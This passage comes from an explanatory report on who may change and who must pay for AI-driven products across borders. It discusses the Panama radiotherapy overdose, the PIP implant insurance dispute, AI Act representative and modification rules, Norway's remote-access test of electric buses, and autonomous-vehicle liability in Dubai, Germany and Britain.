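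The manufacturer then develops a version that predicts instability 15 minutes before it happens. This version might well save lives, but it needs a new application because the plan covers only detecting instability that has already begun. Nurses would also respond differently to a prediction, so the tests in the plan cannot show that the new function is safe. The manufacturer also couldn't use the plan to release a retrained version that detected only 93% of unstable patients, because that version would have failed the protocol's test.

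The plan covers changes that the manufacturer makes under its own protocol. A hospital that retrained the software itself could not rely on the plan and might become a remanufacturer. But a plan can allow for local differences. In the taxi case, D could have specified a permitted range for the passing gap and promised to test every update at both ends of that range. That promise would have required its engineers to run the test that nobody ran before the accident.

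An FDA-approved plan applies only in the United States. The American, Canadian and British regulators published shared principles for such plans in 2023, but one regulator's approval does not bind the others. A manufacturer with customers in several countries may therefore have to keep different versions of its software in use, or hold back an update until every country's regulator has approved it.

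### The radiotherapy accident in Panama

The National Oncology Institute in Panama City treated pelvic cancers with beams of radiation from a cobalt machine. Staff put metal blocks in the beam to shield healthy tissue, and used a planning program to calculate how long each treatment should last. The program came from Multidata Systems International in St Louis, Missouri.

The program accepted no more than four blocks for each beam, but the doctors wanted a fifth for some patients. In August 2000, staff found a way around the limit by entering several blocks as a single block with a hole in it. When they traced the inner and outer outlines in a particular way, the program calculated about twice the correct treatment time and gave no warning.

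The hospital had not tested the new method before using it on patients, and nobody compared the resulting treatment times with a manual calculation. By November, doctors were seeing unusually severe and prolonged diarrhoea. The physicists looked for a mistake but did not find the cause until March 2001.

According to *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama*, the hospital treated 478 patients for pelvic cancers between August 2000 and March 2001, and the error affected 28 of them. By March, three patients had died, possibly from the radiation, and Panama's government asked for international help.

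The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear agency, sent a team of experts at the end of May. The IAEA's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001) found that eight of the 28 patients had already died, five of them probably because of the overexposure. The team expected about three-quarters of the survivors to develop serious complications. By August 2005, 23 of the 28 had died, at least 18 of them from the effects of radiation.

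The IAEA's experts found failures by both the hospital and the foreign manufacturer, Multidata. The hospital should have tested its new procedure and checked the treatment times. Multidata's instructions did not explain clearly enough how to enter the blocks, and its program accepted different ways of entering them without an on-screen warning. Multidata maintained that the program had calculated correctly from what the staff entered, and that a check would have revealed the unexpected result. A check probably would have, but that is a weak defence of the design, because a program that can double a dose when someone traces a line differently ought to warn the user.

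Other hospitals used similar software, so they needed to know quickly. The IAEA told the American Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on 21 May 2001, and the next day it alerted governments through a network meant for nuclear accidents and radiological emergencies. NRC's *Information Notice 2001-08* (2001) then reminded American users to make sure that their planning systems produced the dose the doctor had prescribed, but did not require them to act or reply.

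Panamanian prosecutors charged three of the hospital's physicists, and in November 2004 a court sentenced two of them to four years in prison. In the United States, the FDA investigated Multidata, and in May 2003 a federal court approved a settlement that barred the company from making and distributing devices until it complied with American quality rules. Patients and relatives tried to sue Multidata in Texas, but in 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that the court there had no jurisdiction over the Missouri company.

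Location partly explains why the physicists went to prison and the company faced only a civil order, because it determined which penalties were available. Panama could imprison its own physicists but had no direct way to stop Multidata from selling software. The United States could stop the sales, and had reason to, since American patients were also at risk. The physicists had also left out a basic check on treatments that could kill, which helps explain their harsher punishment.

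Europe's current rules might not have treated this hospital as a manufacturer, because its staff changed their procedure but not the program. Those rules do require a manufacturer to consider foreseeable misuse, which could include entering a fifth block. A local representative would have given Panama's authorities somebody to question and the patients another possible defendant. The representative probably would not have found the error, because it would have checked that documents existed rather than tested every way of tracing a block.

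### PIP and the insurance that stopped at the French border

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with unauthorised, non-medical silicone. PIP sold about a million faulty implants in 65 countries, according to Euronews (2020). The company closed in 2010, and a French court later sentenced its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison and a fine of €75,000.

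PIP was based in the EU and within reach of EU law, but it could not pay European patients' claims. The patients therefore turned to the surgeons, the insurer and TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that had certified PIP's quality system.

French law required device manufacturers to insure themselves against claims. Several insurers refused to cover PIP, so in 2005 a French public authority ordered Allianz to do so. The policy covered only harm that occurred in France. A German woman, identified as RB in court papers, received PIP breast implants in Germany in 2006 and later had them removed on medical advice. She sued her doctor, TÜV Rheinland and Allianz in Germany for €40,000, according to DW's *German can't claim compensation over faulty breast implants* (2020).

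RB argued that the clause broke the EU's ban on discrimination by nationality. In *TUV Rheinland LGA Products and Allianz IARD* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided that the ban did not apply. The ban covers only situations that EU law governs, and EU device law at the time did not require manufacturers to have insurance. RB had also not used her right to move between EU countries, since she had her operation at home. She therefore could not use the ban to set the clause aside and claim on PIP's policy.

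The insurance covered only surgery performed in France, according to *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-581/18* (2020), a Court of Justice of the European Union press release on the advice given to the judges before they ruled. Euronews reported instead that only French victims could claim. Under the limit described in the press release, a German woman who had her operation in Lyon could have been covered, but a French woman who had hers in Munich could not. Most patients would have had the same result under either rule, but the difference helps explain why an argument about nationality was difficult to win.

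The 2017 regulation now requires manufacturers to have financial coverage, so part of RB's problem might not arise today. But the regulation does not expressly require an insurance policy to cover every country where the manufacturer sells, so a buyer would still have to check where the policy applies. If D's insurance covers only accidents in country A, it would not compensate a pedestrian injured in country B, however large the sum insured.

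Courts reached different results on claims against the certifier. PIP had hidden the unauthorised silicone from TÜV Rheinland's inspectors. In 2017, in a case brought by another German patient, the Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the implants, but had to act if it saw evidence that the implants might not comply. Whether it then owed patients compensation was a matter for national law.

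Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected that patient's claim later in 2017, although in 2020 it accepted that patients could in principle sue a certifier. The Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. A solvent certifier can compensate victims after a manufacturer fails, but how much they recover over the same certificate may depend on which country's courts hear the claim.

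### Representatives under the AI Act

The AI Act adopts product law's requirement for a local representative but omits the liability that device law places on that representative. Article 22 covers high-risk AI systems, which face the Act's most demanding safety rules and include many systems used for hiring or for deciding who gets public benefits. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before making such a system available there. The representative must check that the developer has completed the required documents and assessment, and keep the documents for 10 years. If authorities make a reasoned request, the representative must also give them access to the system's automatic logs, to the extent that the developer controls them.

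Article 54 creates a similar role for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. This representative deals mainly with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises those models. The representative checks that the developer has prepared the technical documentation and met its obligations, and supplies information on request. Both kinds of representative must resign and report the resignation if they have reason to think the developer is breaking its obligations.

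| Local contact | Documents it must keep | Liability to injured people under the same law |
|---|---|---|
| EU device representative | Technical documentation, declaration of conformity and any certificate | Yes, if the foreign manufacturer has not met its general obligations |
| US agent for devices | None | None |
| AI Act representative, high-risk system | Technical documentation, declaration of conformity and any certificate | None |
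| AI Act representative, general-purpose model | Technical documentation | None |

Authorities can fine an Article 22 representative that neglects its own duties. For general-purpose models, the Act provides for fines on the developer rather than its representative. An injured person would need to use product liability law or another route to get compensation from either representative.

Article 54 also exempts developers from appointing a representative if they release their model under a free and open-source licence with its weights public, unless the model is capable enough for the Act to treat it as a "systemic risk". This spares small research groups the cost of hiring somebody in Europe, but European authorities may have no local company to question about the models that are hardest to control after release.

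The duty to appoint a representative for a general-purpose model has applied since August 2025. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a May 2026 text of amendments to the AI Act, postpones the high-risk rules, including Article 22, to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

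Article 22 of the AI Act would not apply directly to D's taxis even if country B were in the EU, because the Act puts cars in Section B of Annex I, which lists products whose safety it mostly leaves to their own legislation. The EU's vehicle approval law also requires foreign manufacturers to have a representative.

Medical devices are currently in Section A, so AI in a device can come under both the AI Act and device law. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would move them to Section B. The change is part of a wider revision of device law, which *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026) links to an official evaluation that found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks.

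MedTech Europe, the device industry's association, regrets that the May 2026 amendments to the AI Act kept its requirements in parallel with those of device law, and sees the revision of device law as the next chance to change this. The German Medical Association (2026) opposes such a change unless device law takes over the AI Act's safety requirements for high-risk systems and Article 26, which sets the duties of operators. Article 26 seems particularly important because device law concentrates on manufacturers and the companies that sell their products. Without it, a hospital might lose specific duties to supervise the AI it uses.

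The move would matter less for the representative, because device law would still require a foreign manufacturer of an AI device to have one. Under that law, the representative can be liable to patients.

The European Parliament's health committee voted on the revision on 3 December 2026. It largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and certification companies, warned the same day that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but the PIP case shows what can happen when a certifier misses something. In June, the Council of the European Union reported that Parliament aimed to vote on its position in early 2027. National governments must also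 agree before the revision becomes law.

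## Who may change safety-relevant behavior after delivery?

A company that changes a running AI system needs legal permission and the technical means to do it, and should know enough to judge whether the change is safe. The permission, means and knowledge are often split among different parties. O could narrow its taxis' passing gap because D had put that setting on the panel, but only D had the test records that might have shown how the software behaved so close to parked vehicles. D could send its update to every taxi in the fleet, but did not know what gap O had chosen. Country B's regulator could presumably have forbidden either change, but it could not make one itself and would have struggled to tell from outside whether one was dangerous.

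Laws, licences and contracts set out who may change the system's safety-relevant behavior, so a buyer can look this up. Who is technically able to change it depends on how the engineers built the system, and a buyer may have to examine the vehicle to find out.

### A bus in a Norwegian mine

In the summer of 2025, Ruter, the public transport agency for Oslo and neighbouring Akershus, made such an examination to find out whether a foreign manufacturer could still access a bus remotely after selling it. Its testers drove two electric buses underground, where the rock cut off outside signals (Fortune, 2025). One was a new bus from Yutong, a Chinese manufacturer, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL. Both buses had human drivers, but D's taxis raise the same question.

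According to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, the Yutong bus could receive software remotely, but the VDL bus could not. Yutong had access, through a Romanian SIM card, to the system that controls the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. The cameras had no internet connection, so they could not send pictures abroad.

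Ruter found access that might let the manufacturer turn the buses off remotely, but it did not report that anyone had stopped a bus that way. Some news reports were less careful, including a story in Newsday that said the test had shown the manufacturer could turn them off.

According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, Yutong told a German newspaper that remote control of its buses was "technically impossible" because nothing physically connects the communications unit to the steering, propulsion or brakes. Yutong also said that its remote updates affect only comfort, display and diagnostic functions, and that it sends them only with the operator's explicit approval.

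Ruter's finding seems the stronger evidence, because its experts examined an actual bus and Yutong has a commercial reason to deny the risk. But Yutong knows the design best, so an independent test of the power supply would be useful. Yutong also gives an assurance that it seeks approval before sending updates, but a manufacturer that promises this may still be able to send one without approval.

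Ruter put a filter between the manufacturer and the bus. Only one channel led to the bus's critical functions, so Ruter could isolate it. Ruter could also delay incoming signals and inspect updates before they reached the bus. It expected this to become harder as newer buses integrate more of their systems.

In September 2026, Breivik and Tjomsland were less optimistic in *ITS Norway mener* about how much an operator can learn. Breivik works for ITS Norway, a transport technology association, and Tjomsland for the project behind the tests. They point out that the manufacturer controls the update process, encrypts it and owns the intellectual property, so local people lose track of what the vehicle can do. They also write that, contrary to popular belief, the 2025 tests never showed that removing the SIM card would solve the problem. Ruter's testers had only suggested disconnecting the whole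 communications module, and the project planned to test such measures in autumn 2026. A vehicle may also contain a hidden electronic SIM, or receive signals by Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or satellite.

The same concern applies to vehicles from other countries. Sustainable Bus notes that a new Mercedes coach also takes remote updates. But a government may worry more about a manufacturer in a country it does not cooperate with on security. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Frp krever Kina-stopp for nye busser i Oslo* reports that 305 of Ruter's 1,401 buses came from China and Oslo had ordered another 76.

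Teknisk Ukeblad's *Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Norway's government proposed letting public buyers depart from the zero-emission requirement for buses where security made this necessary. The government also proposed a guide to security in bus purchases and invited comments until 19 November. Movia, Denmark's largest public transport company, planned to tighten its security after the Norwegian test, according to Hemmer-Hansen (2026), in *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine*. A buyer has most influence before it signs the contract, when it can still insist on a way to inspect or refuse updates. For buses already on the road, it has to work with what the manufacturer built.

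Ruter will face the question again with driverless vehicles. In December 2025, Mobileye (2025), an Israeli developer of driving systems, announced that Ruter and the operator Holo would deploy electric vans running Mobileye's software, possibly from spring 2026. The vans would probably be harder to isolate than buses, because nobody on board can take over if a van loses a connection it needs.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

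Ruter was worried about changes by the manufacturer. Article 25 of the AI Act mostly deals with changes by everyone else. It does not forbid an operator to alter a high-risk system, but it can make the operator answer for the altered system as its provider (the Act's word for the developer). Under the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, this happens if an operator, importer, distributor or other third party:

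- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service, although a contract can allocate the obligations differently
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk afterwards
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

A transport company that put its own logo on a high-risk system could therefore become the provider without changing any code. A company could also become a provider by turning a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants, even if it did not change the underlying model.

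Whether a change to a high-risk system is a "substantial modification" depends on the conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, a change is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee or plan it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose that was assessed. A developer can therefore keep some future changes out of this category by assessing them in advance, much as American medical device makers do with predetermined change control plans.

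For the new assessment, the European Commission's general guide to product rules does not require the modifier to repeat tests on aspects the change does not affect.

Once somebody else becomes the provider, the original provider is no longer the provider of "that specific AI system" under the Act. It remains responsible for the unmodified copies it sold to other customers. It must also cooperate with the new provider and supply the information, technical access and other help that the new provider reasonably needs to comply. The 2026 amendments spell out what this includes, where relevant:

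- technical documentation detailed enough to assess whether the system complies
- the system's known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The information about failures may be the most valuable. An operator can learn from experience what a system does well, but it would take many accidents to rediscover all the failures the developer saw in testing. Source code is not on the list, and Article 25 also protects trade secrets, so the two companies could easily disagree about how much access is enough. If a developer abroad refuses access, the operator may have to pursue the developer in another country while the altered system goes unused.

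The developer does not have to provide this help if it has "clearly specified" that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The exception makes most sense for systems that were not high-risk when they were sold. A company that supplies a general chatbot to a million customers cannot reasonably help each of them certify a medical or hiring tool. But an operator that ignores the restriction takes on all of a provider's obligations without a right to the documents it needs to meet them.

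CERRE finds several gaps in the exception. The Act does not specify where the developer must state the restriction or whether the developer must also block the forbidden use technically. A separate rule requires companies that supply components for high-risk systems to agree in writing what information and help they will give. This rule has no matching exception, so a developer that has forbidden high-risk uses might still have to help if its system becomes a component of a high-risk system.

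The Act also does not appear to require whoever modifies a system to tell the original provider. D could stop being the provider of O's taxis without knowing it, and keep sending them updates.

Companies have some time to prepare, since the high-risk rules start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Of the technical standards meant to help them comply, only one, on quality management, had come out by October 2026, according to an updated version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

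The Commission must also issue guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification. The amended law, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96*, sets no deadline for either, but it sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on how the Act fits with other product laws. In June 2026, CERRE said the modification guidelines were still being prepared. The lack of guidance already matters because a hospital or employer that signs a five-year contract today will be using the system when the rules take effect.

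### A recruiting tool that keeps changing

CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a high-risk system for ranking job applicants. The vendor has assessed the system for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's personnel department later uses it to judge employees for promotion, feeding it performance reviews and attendance records of a kind the vendor never tested. The department also adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos and recommends whom to hire.

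CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the original assessment did not anticipate it. The retailer would then be the provider of a hiring system it did not design. It would have to show that the video feature and the promotion scores meet the Act's requirements, with whatever help it could get from the vendor.

CERRE then alters the case so that only one thing changes at a time, and the answers become much less clear.

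| Change | Who makes it | Why it is hard to classify |
|---|---|---|
| Using the tool for every job the retailer advertises | Retailer | The tool does the same task, but for a broader group of people |
| Retraining it periodically on the latest 12 months of applications | Retailer | The data are of the same kind, but accuracy may shift between demographic groups |
| Changing the scoring weights and lowering the shortlist cut-off | Retailer, using the vendor's settings | The code and training data stay the same, but the risks may not |
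| Replacing the general-purpose model inside the tool | Vendor | Accuracy may change significantly |

Whether a change counts as a substantial modification depends largely on what the vendor's assessment covered. Suppose the vendor assessed the tool for shortlists of between 10% and 30% of applicants. A retailer that shortlists 25% is using the tool as assessed, but one that shortlists 60% might be making a substantial modification just by moving a slider, if the new cut-off affects the tool's compliance.

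CERRE therefore sees the scope of the first assessment as a strategic choice for the vendor. A broad assessment requires more testing by the vendor but leaves customers free to adjust the tool, while a narrow one is cheaper for the vendor but passes the cost of reassessment to any customer that needs something different. An operator would benefit from checking which settings the vendor has assessed before signing, since the settings screen may include options that were not assessed.

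If replacing the underlying model is a substantial change, the vendor must carry out a new assessment because it is already the provider. The retailer's legal role stays the same, but the tool may suddenly rank applicants differently. Article 25 gives the retailer no right to refuse the new model or keep the old one, so it would need to have negotiated that right in its contract.

Small updates could also add up to a large change even if none is substantial alone. CERRE suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check for this, but warns about the cost. It otherwise wants routine updates to stay outside the rules on substantial modification. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that supported or gave input to the paper's series, and companies like these would benefit from that approach. The argument still has some force, because vendors would have a reason to leave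 known faults in place longer if every correction required a new assessment.

CERRE proposes that the guidelines also cover changes to human oversight. For example, if the retailer stopped asking a recruiter to review rejected applications, the tool's mistakes would affect more people even though the tool had not changed.

### A hospital where nobody changed the failing system

CERRE's hospital case is harder, because everyone may have followed the rules. A large hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors to look after surgical patients:

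1. A risk score estimates, before the operation, the patient's chance of dying within 30 days or having a major complication.
2. An anaesthesia adviser suggests drug doses during the operation, and is more cautious with patients who have a high risk score.
3. A ward monitor watches for signs of deterioration afterwards. It sounds an alarm sooner for high-risk patients, and waits longer for low-risk ones so that nurses get fewer false alarms.
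4. A bed planner uses the monitor's estimates to help decide who needs intensive care and who can go home.

The vendor of the risk score then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared this type of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the anaesthesia adviser and the ward monitor may now receive scores outside the range their vendors validated them on.

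Suppose the old score put an 80-year-old woman in the high-risk group, and the new one puts her in the low-risk group. The new score may well be more accurate, but the ward monitor now waits longer before sounding an alarm for her, and its vendor tested that longer wait mainly on younger patients. If she deteriorates overnight, the nurse may arrive too late. The bed planner may also have marked her as ready to go home.

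The vendor of the risk score knows what it changed, and the vendor of the monitor knows which patients it used for testing. The hospital knows that the two systems are connected. Nobody knows enough to predict the late alarm, although each company is allowed and able to run its own product. CERRE asks how the law should divide responsibility in such a case but does not answer the question.

The hospital seems the natural party to coordinate the checks, since it connected the systems. It could do this only if the vendor of the risk score gave it notice and a version to test before the update went live. The AI Act has few rules on how the companies along the chain should notify each other of changes. The compatibility check that aircraft installers commonly make would be a useful model.

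### Dubai's licensed agent

Dubai's Law No. 9 of 2023 allows only an authorised agent to maintain, repair or modify a driverless vehicle, including its driving system, according to *Driverless Cars and Delivery Drones* by Saoudi, Abu Tayeh and Kim. The agent is a company with exclusive rights to distribute the vehicles, and operators can buy them only through it. The agent must also update the driving system when Dubai's road and traffic systems change.

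The operator runs the taxis from day to day. The Roads and Transport Authority (RTA), Dubai's transport regulator, decides where they may drive and sets their speed limits, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid issues law regulating operations of autonomous vehicles in Dubai*. So neither the agent nor the operator can raise those limits.

In November 2025, the RTA added detailed regulations in Administrative Resolution No. 939. The law firm Bracewell (2026) explains that an agent may not activate a driving system without the RTA's prior approval, and must disable it immediately if it endangers the public. Software updates must be timely and secure. If a vehicle malfunctions, the operator must regain control without delay.

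Gulf News' *RTA sets safety, licensing and operational standards for self-driving vehicles* reports that a vehicle's licence depends on its autonomous systems having no unauthorised modifications. Operators must also tell the RTA about technical faults immediately.

The AI Act lets almost anyone modify a system, but a large enough modification changes who is responsible. Dubai restricts who may make even a small modification. This helps the regulator, which can object to a new setting without first deciding whether it is "substantial" and knows which local company should have made the change.

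An agent with the exclusive right to modify the software may not be able to do so, because it is a distributor and the foreign developer will often keep the source code and signing keys. If the developer sends an update straight from abroad to taxis in Dubai, it is debatable whether the agent has carried out the modification or the developer has bypassed the agent. The agent's contract with the developer would need to settle this, for example by requiring the agent's consent before each release.

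Neither Bracewell nor PwC's *Legal bulletin* (2026) describes a separate RTA approval for every update. But PwC says operators must keep meeting performance standards that the RTA publishes on its website. An update that made the taxis drive worse could therefore put the operator in breach, even if the agent or the developer had installed it. PwC also stresses that the operator remains primarily accountable to the RTA despite the agent's role.

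The duty to disable a system also requires engineering that lets the agent do so safely. Cutting off the driving software while a taxi is in fast traffic could cause the accident the agent is trying to prevent. Neighbouring Ras Al Khaimah addressed this in a January 2026 law that, according to Bracewell, requires vehicles to enter a safe mode automatically when they cannot continue driving themselves.

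### Applying the rules to O's gap and D's update

Article 25, like Article 22, would not directly govern the taxis, but its approach is useful for working out what each company should have done.

As under device law, O's position would depend on whether D had assessed the narrower gap. If D had not, O might have become the provider. But D would then have to give O the technical documentation, the known failure modes and enough access to test the altered taxi. O would probably not know to ask for these, since it thought it was adjusting a setting that D had offered.

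D's update clearly affected safety too. If D had planned for such updates in its original assessment and stayed within the plan, it could release this one without a new conformity assessment. Otherwise, D would need to assess the updated system first.

If O had already become the provider by narrowing the gap when D sent its update, D would arguably have been a third party modifying O's system, and a substantial change might have made D the provider again. Article 25 does not address a system that two companies keep modifying in turn, and it would be unfortunate if which company counts as the provider depended on whose change came last.

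The accident may also have happened without any substantial modification. If D had assessed the narrower gap with the old software and planned the update in advance, each change could have been acceptable on its own, as in the hospital.

If the setting counts as part of the driving system, Dubai's rules would probably have stopped O from changing the gap without asking the agent. Because the agent is also responsible for updates, one company would have had reason to know about both changes. The agent might not have recognised the danger without D's help, but it could have told D's engineers which gap to test. However, O's taxis would have stayed stuck behind delivery vans until the agent and D dealt with the request.

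O could also try Ruter's method and hold D's update back, which it could do without understanding the code. It could install the update on five taxis, keep the narrower gap, and run them past parked vans and moving dummies on a closed track before updating the other 195. This would work only if D's system let O delay the installation. A long delay could be dangerous if the update also fixed a serious fault, and in Dubai it might break the requirement for timely updates. D and O could agree in advance on a short testing period for ordinary updates and a faster procedure for urgent ones, with the taxis returning to the factory gap until somebody has tested the update with the narrower gap.

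## When must the operator pay for the harm?

The pedestrian hit by O's taxi will have medical bills long before D and O agree on whether the narrower gap or the update caused the accident. Some legal systems therefore make the operator or its insurer pay the victim first. The companies can argue about the cause afterwards, and whoever paid may be able to recover the money from the party at fault.

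### Why start with the operator?

A pedestrian in country B can usually find O, which has an office there, a licence to run taxis and, in most countries, a legal duty to insure them. Finding D would be harder, and proving in country A how D's prediction software works would be harder still. O is better placed to pursue D because it has a contract with D and can threaten to buy its next 200 taxis from another company.

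O also chose to put driverless taxis on B's streets, and it keeps the fares. Stephan Appt, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Dubai law promotes autonomous vehicle use on public roads* (2023), considers operator liability fair because the operator introduces the technology to the public. He compares it with the strict liability that owners of ordinary vehicles have had for decades. An operator that pays for accidents also has good reason to clean its sensors, avoid junctions that flood and choose a careful developer.

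The main objection to holding the operator liable is that it may control very little of what failed, particularly if the developer's update caused the accident. Making the operator pay does little to make the developer more careful unless the operator can recover the money from the developer. If the developer expects nobody to sue it across a border, it can set its prices as if accidents abroad cost nothing.

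This objection is strongest where recourse doesn't work, because O then in effect insures D without receiving a premium. If O can recover D's share, it loses some time and legal fees by paying first.

### Dubai: the operator pays

Article 14 of Dubai's Law No. 9 of 2023 requires the operator of a driverless vehicle to compensate people for injury or property damage that the vehicle causes. The operator can then try to recover that money from "the real culprit" under the general rules of liability. The law took effect on 13 July 2023, and Bracewell confirmed in August 2026 that it still applied throughout Dubai, including its free zones.

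The law does not make D automatically liable to O, so O would have to prove its claim under the general rules. That could be difficult if D has the test records. The phrase "the real culprit" also fits an accident with one cause better than O's, in which both companies changed something.

The operator may be hard to identify. In *The Legal Nature of the Operator's Liability*, Alqaydi (2025) points out that the law has only this one article on civil liability. The law defines an operator as anyone whom the RTA, Dubai's transport regulator, has authorised to carry on the activity, including the vehicle's owner. Alqaydi finds this definition too vague to identify the operators who are not owners. On a broad reading, a foreign developer that held a permit for the service could also be an operator, and the victim could claim from it directly.

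Article 14 also protects the RTA from liability to third parties for harm that results from using the vehicles. The RTA sets the taxis' speed limits, so this exempts a party with some influence over the risk.

### Germany: the vehicle's holder pays

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in July 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas and divided the safety duties among three parties. The holder, the person or company that runs the vehicle at its own expense and decides how to use it, must maintain it and arrange for supervision. The technical supervisor is a person who can switch off the driving system remotely or approve a manoeuvre when the vehicle is stuck. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle is secure against attack, supply a manual and offer training.

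Liability only partly follows this division. Under section 7 of the act, the holder is strictly liable for death, injury and property damage arising from the vehicle's operation, except in cases of force majeure (an extraordinary outside event). A software fault would not normally qualify. The supervisor is liable only for carelessness, and the holder's compulsory insurance must also cover the supervisor. The manufacturer is liable under product liability and negligence law.

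Section 12 limits the holder's strict liability to €10 million for all the deaths and injuries in one accident involving an autonomous driving function, and €2 million for property damage. Both limits are twice the ordinary ones. To recover more, victims have to prove fault.

O would be the holder of its taxis. If D's staff in country A supervised them remotely and carelessly approved a manoeuvre that injured the pedestrian, O would still have to pay. The pedestrian could also claim directly from O's motor insurer. This would help in Munich, where published accounts of the Momenta pilot name no separate fleet manager. An injured pedestrian could trace the insurer from the number plate without first working out how Uber and Momenta had divided the work.

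### Britain: the insurer pays

Under Part 1 of Britain's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the insurer is liable if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. If the vehicle is uninsured because the law exempts it, the owner is liable instead. The purpose, according to Hogan Lovells' *The road ahead*, is to spare victims a long and costly claim against the manufacturer.

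After paying, the insurer can claim against anyone liable for the accident under ordinary negligence or product liability law, as HSF Kramer's *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018) explains. The victim's own carelessness reduces the payment.

The victim must show that the vehicle caused the accident. Hogan Lovells describes this as proving only that the vehicle "was at fault", but it is hard to say what fault means for a machine. When a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, the court might compare the taxi's response with a careful human driver's or with what its sensors and brakes could have achieved, and the two comparisons could give different answers.

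Section 4 of the act has an exception that matters for O. According to Freeths' *Automated & Electric Vehicles Act 2018* (2018), a policy can limit or exclude the insurer's liability if the insured person altered the software or failed to install a safety-critical update. An update is safety-critical if the vehicle would be unsafe to use without it. The exclusion affects only the insured person's own losses. The insurer must still pay an injured pedestrian, but it can then recover the money from the insured person as far as the policy allows.

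If O delayed D's update for a week to test it and an accident happened that week, O's insurer might therefore bill O for the harm. O could argue that the update was not safety-critical, or that installing it untested would have been more dangerous. O would do better to agree on a testing period with the insurer beforehand. The case of the narrower gap is less clear, because changing a setting on D's panel may not count as altering the software.

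Part 1 has been in force since 21 April 2021, but it covers only vehicles that the government has listed as able to drive themselves safely, and in 2025 the government had still listed none. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. In 2025, the government said it aimed to start the full authorisation scheme in the second half of 2027.

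The new entity would be an obvious company for an insurer to claim against after paying a victim, but the insurer would still have to prove negligence or a defect, because authorisation does not by itself make the entity liable for damages. The scheme at least ensures that the insurer knows which company to investigate.

| Place | Who pays the victim first | Whom the payer can pursue | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
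| Dubai | Operator | The "real culprit", under general liability rules | In force since July 2023 |
| Germany | Vehicle holder or its insurer | A supervisor or manufacturer that is liable | In force since July 2021 |
| Britain | Insurer | Anyone else liable for the accident, which may include the authorised self-driving entity | Insurer's liability in force since April 2021; full authorisation scheme planned for late 2027 |

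### Who loses if D cannot be reached?

Suppose a court in country B values the pedestrian's injury at 1,000,000 in the local currency. It finds D 60% at fault, O 30%, and the pedestrian 10%, for stepping out without looking. The pedestrian bears that 10%, which leaves 900,000 to collect.

Under joint and several liability, the pedestrian can collect the whole 900,000 from O. O then has to seek 600,000 from D abroad. Under liability by share, O pays only its own 300,000, and the pedestrian has to seek the other 600,000 from D.

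If D pays its full share, D bears 600,000 and O bears 300,000 under either rule. The results differ when D is bankrupt or no court can make it pay. O must then cover the missing 600,000 under joint and several liability, while under liability by share the pedestrian goes without it.

Some American laws take a middle course and reallocate a share that nobody can collect. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in a study of how mock jurors allocate fault, list several such rules and find that they usually divide the missing share in proportion to the remaining parties' fault. O and the pedestrian were 30% and 10% at fault, so O would take on three-quarters of the missing 600,000, bringing its total to 750,000, and the pedestrian would bear the other quarter. These rules mostly concern insolvent defendants, so O might argue that they do not cover a solvent company in another country.

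Some other American states impose joint and several liability only on a defendant that was mostly at fault. This would not help the pedestrian, because that defendant is D, which cannot be reached. A few states still deny any compensation to a victim who was even slightly at fault.

| Rule | What O pays if nobody can collect from D | Who bears D's missing 600,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | 900,000 | O |
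| Liability by share, with reallocation | 750,000 | O bears 450,000 and the pedestrian 150,000 |
| Liability by share | 300,000 | Pedestrian |
| Joint and several liability only above 50% fault | 300,000 | Pedestrian |
| No compensation for a victim at fault | 0 | Pedestrian, who also loses O's 300,000 |

D may also be reachable but expensive to sue. Suppose a claim in country A costs 100,000 in legal fees and has an even chance of recovering the 600,000. Suing would then gain 200,000 on average. O could reasonably take that risk, particularly if it expects more accidents and more claims against D. The pedestrian would face the same odds under liability by share, but might not have 100,000 to risk.

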